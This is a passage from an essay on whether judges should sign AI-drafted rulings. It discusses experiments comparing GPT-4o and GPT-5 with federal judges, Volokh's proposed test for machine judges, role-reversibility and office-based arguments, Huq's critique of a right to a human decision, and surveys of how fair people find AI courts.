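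Defenders of the present rules can reply that one named, responsible person is better than none. If responsibility were divided, the administration could blame the supplier, the supplier could point to the judge's review, and the judge could cite her caseload. The borrower might spend years finding out which of them had mishandled his receipt. When the judge who signs is solely responsible, he knows whose order to challenge, and she has a reason to refuse a draft she has not had time to check.

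This is a good reason to keep the judge answerable for the order, but it does not excuse everyone else. A higher court can correct the order without deciding who was most at fault. A disciplinary body can reduce the judge's penalty if her workload made proper review impossible, and a separate inspection can examine the administration that set the workload. But a heavy caseload should not be a complete defence, since a judge who knows she has not read the file can at least delay signing or tell the court's president that she needs more time.

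### What administrations owe the judges who sign

Time for review matters most. Suppose proper review of a draft takes 30 minutes and a judge has six hours a day for it. She can review 12 drafts. If the court expects her to sign 30, she must delay 18, shorten her review or sign some unread, and making her responsible for all 30 does not change that. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* quotes supporters of AI who argue that it can ease backlogs caused by a shortage of judges and support staff. It can, but if court administrators raise targets to use up all the time saved, none is left for checking the drafts.

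Judges also need tools that have been tested on their kind of work. Council of Europe guidelines call for generative AI tailored to judicial processes and deployed under public control. Public control lets a court find and correct faults without depending entirely on a supplier, but it does not make a tool accurate. Before using a drafting system on debt claims, a court administration should try it on closed files and tell judges which documents it misses and how often. A judge who knows the system has trouble with handwriting can check handwritten receipts first.

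Respondents to the survey of federal judges discussed earlier said that AI adoption was outpacing training, according to Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026). Three American judges set up the Judicial AI Consortium to help fill the gap. In Europe, the group drafting the CCJE's opinion on AI has also examined the role of training, according to the Council of Europe's *Second meeting of the Working Group to draft the CCJE Opinion*. The trial in Pakistan suggests that a course designed for judges can change what they delegate.

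A training course can also give a court's administration an excuse. If a judge has attended a session on automation bias and later signs a bad draft, her superiors can say they warned her, even if they gave her only four minutes for the file. Courts could avoid this by letting judges report that they lack the time to review their drafts, and by excusing the delay until someone reduces their caseload.

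## Why should a human decide if the machine's draft is as good?

Giving judges time to review drafts is expensive, and a court would have less reason to pay for it if the drafts were as good as what its judges would write. Whether a human should still decide is partly a legal question, partly a moral one and partly a question about public opinion. An order is legal if it meets the law's conditions, and most countries' laws assume a human judge. It is morally legitimate if the borrower in the debt claim has good reason to treat it as binding even though he thinks it wrong. It has public acceptance if people in fact regard it as fair.

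An order can have one of these qualities without the others. A legislature could authorise software to decide debt claims, which would settle the legal question but not answer any moral complaint the borrower has. The public may trust a court whose judges sign drafts unread because nobody outside the court knows they do this.

### A war-crimes appeal decided by judges, students and software

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 American federal judges had already decided in an experiment by the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn. The case was adapted from the trial of Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav army chief who had supported Bosnian Serb forces that attacked civilians. The legal issue was whether a person aids a war crime only if he "specifically directed" his help towards it.

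Spamann and Klöhn varied the earlier ruling that judges received and the defendant. Some judges received a ruling that supported the conviction because it did not require specific direction, while others received one that favoured reversal because it did. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. His character was meant to be legally irrelevant. Spamann and Klöhn later gave the same materials to 91 law students, and Posner and Saran ran each of the four versions 25 times on GPT-4o. The percentages below are derived from the reported differences between groups.

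| Version of the case | Judges upholding the conviction | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic defendant, precedent supports conviction | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Sympathetic defendant, precedent favours reversal | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic defendant, precedent supports conviction | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Unsympathetic defendant, precedent favours reversal | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The judges treated the remorseful defendant more leniently, mostly when precedent was against him. GPT-4o followed precedent to a statistically significant degree, but the defendant's character had no significant effect on its decisions. It resembled the students in this, and Posner and Saran call both "formalist", meaning that they applied only the legal materials.

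GPT-4o followed precedent less faithfully than that label suggests. It upheld the conviction in 38 of the 50 runs in which precedent favoured reversal, perhaps because most real appeals fail and its training text reflects that. The precedent was also only persuasive, so a judge could lawfully depart from it. The figures for judges are uncertain too, because each percentage is based on about eight people. The judges upheld the sympathetic man's conviction twice as often when precedent favoured him as when it didn't, which no theory of judging easily explains.

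The trial judgment was too long for GPT-4o to process, so the model worked from summaries it had generated itself. When Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with the same settings, 24 of the 100 runs gave a different outcome, although the overall pattern held. They also tried newer models, some of which could process the full documents. In twelve of fourteen reruns, the results were still closer to the students' than to the judges', though a few showed some response to sympathy.

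Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, then tested AI models on a more ordinary case. Klerman and Spamann had asked 61 federal judges which state's law governed a car accident in which a passenger was badly hurt. Her pain and suffering damages were $750,000, which Kansas law capped at $250,000 and Nebraska law did not cap. Some judges had to apply a fixed rule, the law of the place where the accident happened. Others had to apply a looser standard, the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the researchers took to be the state where both people lived. The judges reached the legally correct answer 52 percent of the time, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached it every time. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the more sympathetic side.

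### Does following the law more closely make a better judge?

Posner and Saran doubt that the machine's draft is as good. They draw on legal realism, which holds that judges do depart from formal rules for moral and practical reasons, and should be able to. On this view, judges keep the law tolerable by bending rules to avoid absurd results, so software that never does this is dangerous. They add that GPT-4o decided like the students, so anyone who thinks it is a better judge than professionals must also think students are.

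That last argument is weaker than it looks, because a student who reads a precedent correctly is right about it despite her inexperience. She may be a poor judge for other reasons, such as not knowing how to run a hearing, but the experiment did not test those.

The realist defence also fits the war-crimes case better than the car accident. In the car accident case, the judges were right 52 percent of the time, about what chance would produce with two possible answers, and they did not favour the more deserving party. It is hard to see their departures from the law as wise. Some of the judges may have been using the discretion that the looser standard gave them, as Posner and Saran point out, and they had only 50 minutes. But departures from the law support the case for human judging only if they follow some worthwhile reason, and the experiment did not find one.

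In both experiments, the facts were agreed before anyone decided the case. The results are therefore good evidence that current models can apply settled law to agreed facts, but very little evidence of how they would resolve conflicting accounts in a dispute like the debt claim.

Sympathy had apparently moved the judges, but it appeared in none of the explanations given by the judges, the students or GPT-4o. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to decide the first version of the case as a legal realist, it upheld the conviction as before, but this time it cited policy and the realities of war. A court applying the reasons test would look only at the published justification, so it would have missed the influence of sympathy on the judges and been offered a choice of justifications for GPT-4o's decision.

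### Volokh's case for judging by results

The American law professor Eugene Volokh defended machine judges before any software could write a passable opinion. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), he argued that a program is good enough to judge if it reliably produces opinions that informed readers find sound, regardless of how it produces them.

Volokh proposed a test named after John Henry, the railway worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average judges write opinions on the same cases. A panel, perhaps of retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing which the program wrote, and decides which are persuasive. The program passes if it persuades at least as often as the average human. Volokh chose persuasion because people disagree about what is correct, fair or wise, but every reader can say whether an opinion convinced her. For findings of fact,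 he wanted a different test, based on recorded testimony from cases where the organisers know the truth.

The court would give the program more authority in stages. The program would first write opinions to a judge's instructions, then propose results for her to accept or refuse. If judges almost never had to revise its proposals, the court could make it a judge, much as a law firm stops checking every brief by an associate once she becomes a partner. Volokh expected the program to make judging cheaper, faster and also fairer, because a court can test it for bias by giving it the same case twice and changing only a witness's race. Nobody can run that test reliably on a human judge, who would remember the first hearing.

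He answered the obvious objections. To the objection that a program cannot sincerely report why it reached a result, he replied that human judges often can't either, and the war-crimes experiment supports him. To the objection that a program cannot feel compassion, he replied that litigants need compassion in the judgment more than in the judge, and that the panel could be told to look for it. Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, goes further and argues that textualists, who hold that judges should apply the words of a statute as written, are committed to welcoming machine judges. In Kieffaber's imagined republic, people could also ask the software for a ruling before they act, so a borrower could find out what kind of receipt would protect him.

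The panel is the test's weak point, because its members would have to study the whole file to notice what an opinion leaves out, which would make the test slow and expensive. A good average score may also hide failures that always affect the same people, such as litigants whose evidence is handwritten. Volokh would reply that human judges have blind spots too, which is true, but they usually differ from the machine's.

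Under this scheme, once the program has passed the test, the judge's review adds little but expense. Until then her review is essential, because the rate at which judges revise the drafts is the evidence for promoting the program. If they sign without reading, a low revision rate is not evidence that the drafts are good, and the court can no longer find out whether they are. Volokh also accepted that the US Constitution contemplates human judges and that replacing them would need an amendment with broad support. Judges who sign unread drafts bring in the machine judge without the test or the amendment, so even the best-known defence of machine judging does not justify what they do.

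### Does judging need abilities that software lacks?

One reply to Volokh is that a text can look like a judgment without being one. Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen, whose argument Volokh discusses, rely on Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and merely behaving in accordance with it. A parrot trained to say "objection" at the right moments behaves in accordance with the rules of evidence. On this view, following the rules requires sharing the practices that give them their meaning and treating them as binding. Volokh answers that litigants need results consistent with the rules and don't need the decision-maker to have a particular inner state.

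Other critics list the abilities that each stage of a case requires. To find the facts, a judge has to question people and read their reactions. To apply the law, she has to interpret vague terms and use discretion, often moving back and forth between the facts and the rule as each changes how she sees the other. To justify the result, she has to give her actual reasons for deciding, whereas a program's justification may have no connection with how it reached the outcome. These critics think judges and programs differ in kind, so better software would not close the gap.

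This is risky as a prediction about performance, because critics have said for years that language models cannot handle one legal task or another, and the models have since learned to do many of them. GPT-5 earned its perfect score partly on a vague standard, the kind that was supposed to need human judgment. The claim about justification is harder to dismiss, because it does not depend on how well the program performs. When a judge writes that she rejected the receipt because the borrower contradicted himself, she is telling him what persuaded her, and he can try to show that it should not have. If a program generates the same sentence, the borrower gets an argument, but not anyone's actual reason for rejecting the receipt.

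This argument doesn't strictly require the judge to deliberate before she sees the draft. People often adopt reasons that somebody else thought of first, and a judge who studies the file, tests the draft's explanation and finds it convincing can honestly sign it as her own. If she only skims the draft before signing, the reasons belong to no one. Even after careful study, she can adopt a report of how a witness behaved only if she was there.

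### A judge who could be in the borrower's place

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) defend human judgment on a ground that would hold however good the software became. They argue that in a democracy, people who judge should also be liable to be judged, and they add, half in jest, that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft knows that she could one day be in his place. That knowledge gives the decision a sense of "there but for the grace of god" and makes it an act of self-government, since the community is applying its rules to itself.

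Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) connect this to mercy in a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*. They consider mercy essential to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. They would keep some decisions for humans even if machines did better by every practical measure.

The argument is strongest in criminal trials, and juries are its model. It is weaker for a professional judge in a debt claim. She could in theory be sued over a loan, but with a secure salary she may be nearly as far removed from the borrower's life as a program is. Opponents can also argue that exchangeable roles are only a means to other goods, such as restraint and equal concern, which a well-designed program might provide in another way. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez would presumably answer that a program's restraint is a setting somebody chose, while a judge who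 shows mercy could have refused it at that moment.

The war-crimes experiment shows how hard it is to tell mercy from error. The judges were kinder to the man who regretted the violence, while GPT-4o, even when told to take sympathy into account, produced text that acknowledged his remorse and set it aside. But the issue was whether he was guilty, and remorse, though normally a reason for a lighter sentence, has little to do with that. The judges also never admitted that his remorse had influenced them, so the prosecution could not have objected.

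In *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, an essay for trial lawyers, the California appellate lawyer Jeffrey Ehrlich (2026) lists what people want from a judge: accuracy, fidelity to the law, no stake in the result, emotional discipline, productivity, and the capacity to see that a legally correct result is unacceptable. He rates software as good as or better than judges on everything but the last, which he calls conscience. Judges use it quietly, by finding an ambiguity in a statute or a difference between two cases. When Anthony Kline, a California appellate judge, openly refused in 1997 to follow a precedent he thought destructive, the state's disciplinary commission opened proceedings against him. Ehrlich concedes that the quiet method is uneven and escapes scrutiny.

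The role-reversal argument requires a judge who could be in the borrower's position and who considers his case with that in mind. A signature ensures only the first, since the person who signs can be sued or prosecuted like anyone else. A draft can prevent the second by leaving out facts that would have troubled her. Suppose the borrower paid in cash because he had no bank account, and kept the only kind of record he could. A draft might omit this as irrelevant to the burden of proof, and a judge who first learned of the case from that draft would not know there was anything to be troubled by. Of all the arguments for a human judge, this one gives the most support to a rule that she should hear the parties or read the file before she opens the draft.

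### Authority comes from the office

Suppose a retired professor hears about the debt claim, studies the papers and publishes a judgment on her website that is better than anything the local court would produce. Her judgment does not oblige the borrower to pay. He must pay if the judge orders him to, even if the judge's reasoning is worse, because the law gives the judge's office the power to settle the dispute. On this view, the quality of a machine's draft cannot determine who should decide. The draft, like the professor's judgment, has no legal force until someone with authority adopts it.

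Volokh's concession about the Constitution supports this as a matter of law. He said that the oath judges swear and the salary they receive suggest the office is meant for people. But he regarded both as means to good results, and thought the public could choose other means. If authority comes from the office and the public defines the office, a constitutional amendment could presumably give the office to a program. A defender of human judges then needs the further premise that whoever holds public power must be able to answer for using it. A person can explain herself, feel the force of criticism, and lose her post, but a program that a court switches off has not answered to anyone.

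This argument is the easiest one for a signature to satisfy, because adopting a text is a normal way of exercising an office, as when ministers sign letters that officials wrote. But the office gives the judge a power to decide, and if she signs without considering the claim, she has not used that power. She also can't answer for an order whose grounds she doesn't know. She can deliberate after the machine has produced its draft, as long as she does so before signing.

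Ehrlich describes a court that already separates drafting from deciding. The Riverside division of California's appeal court sends the parties a tentative opinion in every appeal, a month or two before the hearing. He has heard its judges discuss what "the tentative says" as if someone else had written it, and he suspects that a research attorney often did. He can imagine the court announcing that software wrote the tentative and asking the lawyers what it got wrong. That would meet the argument from office better than a private review would, because the judges would have to hear objections to the draft before adopting it. The borrower's lawyer, for example, could point to the missing receipt. It would help less in a debt claim where the borrower has no lawyer, and the draft would still be everyone's starting point.

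A procedure can also leave a human with little more than formal authority by making it harder to reject the machine's draft than to sign it. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have software draft rulings on unemployment benefits, cutting the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee who agrees with the draft signs it. If he disagrees, he revises it and the agency investigates the discrepancy. These are administrative decisions, not court judgments, but the arrangement would be just as troubling in a court.

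### Huq's doubts about a right to a human decision

The governments of most of the world's population have endorsed some form of a right to a human decision, according to *The right to human decision*, a paper on AI ethics guidelines. In the usual version, a human with final authority reviews the software's decision. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, concluded that such a right has no general justification.

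Huq considered four grounds for a right to a human decision. The first was accuracy, which across the population does not favour humans where machines make fewer mistakes. Under public pressure, the city of Flint in Michigan gave up a highly effective program for finding dangerous water pipes and returned to human choices that found far fewer of them. The second ground was the individual's interest in taking part and offering reasons. The third was the worry that a machine gives no individual consideration or reasoned judgment, and the fourth was harm to society, especially through shifts in power. Huq found that none of these supports a general right to a human decision. He proposed instead a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that would incorporate due process, privacy and equality. Calibration ordinarily means that a program's confidence matches its record, so that about 90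 percent of the claims it rates as 90 percent likely to succeed do succeed.

The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, a commentary on Huq's article, concludes that people should insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

Huq was writing about programs that use large amounts of past data to predict outcomes, such as who will miss a bail hearing. He excluded many of the matters that now go to civil or criminal trial, and he would not use machines where a decision involves morally charged judgment or where there is nothing suitable to predict. Whether this receipt belongs to this loan is a question about one past event, with no obvious quantity to calibrate against. Someone can therefore accept everything Huq wrote and still object to a machine-drafted judgment in a disputed case.

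Huq also observed that people design and train every program, so a claim to a human decision is a claim about when a human takes part. One of his examples supports late involvement. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, and she was refused housing assistance until a conscientious employee investigated the result. By Huq's reasoning, a judge's signature is worth having only if the review behind it makes decisions more accurate or protects some other right.

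### What people regard as fair

Public opinion is a separate matter, which researchers usually study by describing a court procedure to people and asking how fair it seems. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two such experiments, in which people rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer than the same proceedings before an AI judge. This "human-AI fairness gap" shrank when the AI judge held a hearing or gave decisions that people could interpret. In some comparisons, an AI judge that did both seemed no less fair than a human one.

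The reasons behind the ratings fit poorly with the philosophical arguments. Participants preferred human judges mainly because they expected them to be more accurate and thorough. Doubts about whether the judge would understand the litigant's perspective or let him have his say mattered less. If so, much of the gap could close as people come to believe that the software is accurate, as the Regulatory Review's commentary also predicts. The role-reversal argument would be unaffected because it doesn't depend on accuracy, but fewer people would support it.

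*Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments with 1,822 participants in total. Participants recognised that an algorithm would be cheaper and faster, but they trusted a human judge more and were more willing to go to court before one. Trust in the algorithm was especially low in emotionally complex cases, so a custody dispute would probably provoke more resistance than the debt claim.

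Human involvement can restore perceived fairness, at least outside the courts. In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) described decisions about policing, school admissions and refugee placement, and asked people how fair they were. People rated machine predictions with a lot of human involvement as fairest, above both full human discretion and machine predictions with little human involvement. They rated full automation as least fair. In *Algorithms in the Court*, Barysé and Sarel (2024) found that people thought it fairer for a court to use algorithms to gather information than to analyse it or choose the outcome.

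All four studies collected their answers before chatbots came into general use, and attitudes may have changed since. None of them covered a judge who signs a full ruling written by a language model. The respondents also had nothing at stake, and a borrower who has just lost $4,000 may care much more than they did about who read his receipt.

Even a large effect of human review on perceived fairness would not show that courts review drafts properly, because participants respond only to a description of the review. If the researcher tells them that a judge examined the machine's proposal carefully, they accept this, and they would give the same ratings if it were false. A court can therefore gain as much trust by announcing careful review as by carrying it out, at least until somebody exposes the deception. A judge who studies the file for two days and then discloses that software helped with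 the wording may also lose trust she has earned, while a colleague who signs unread drafts and discloses nothing remains trusted.
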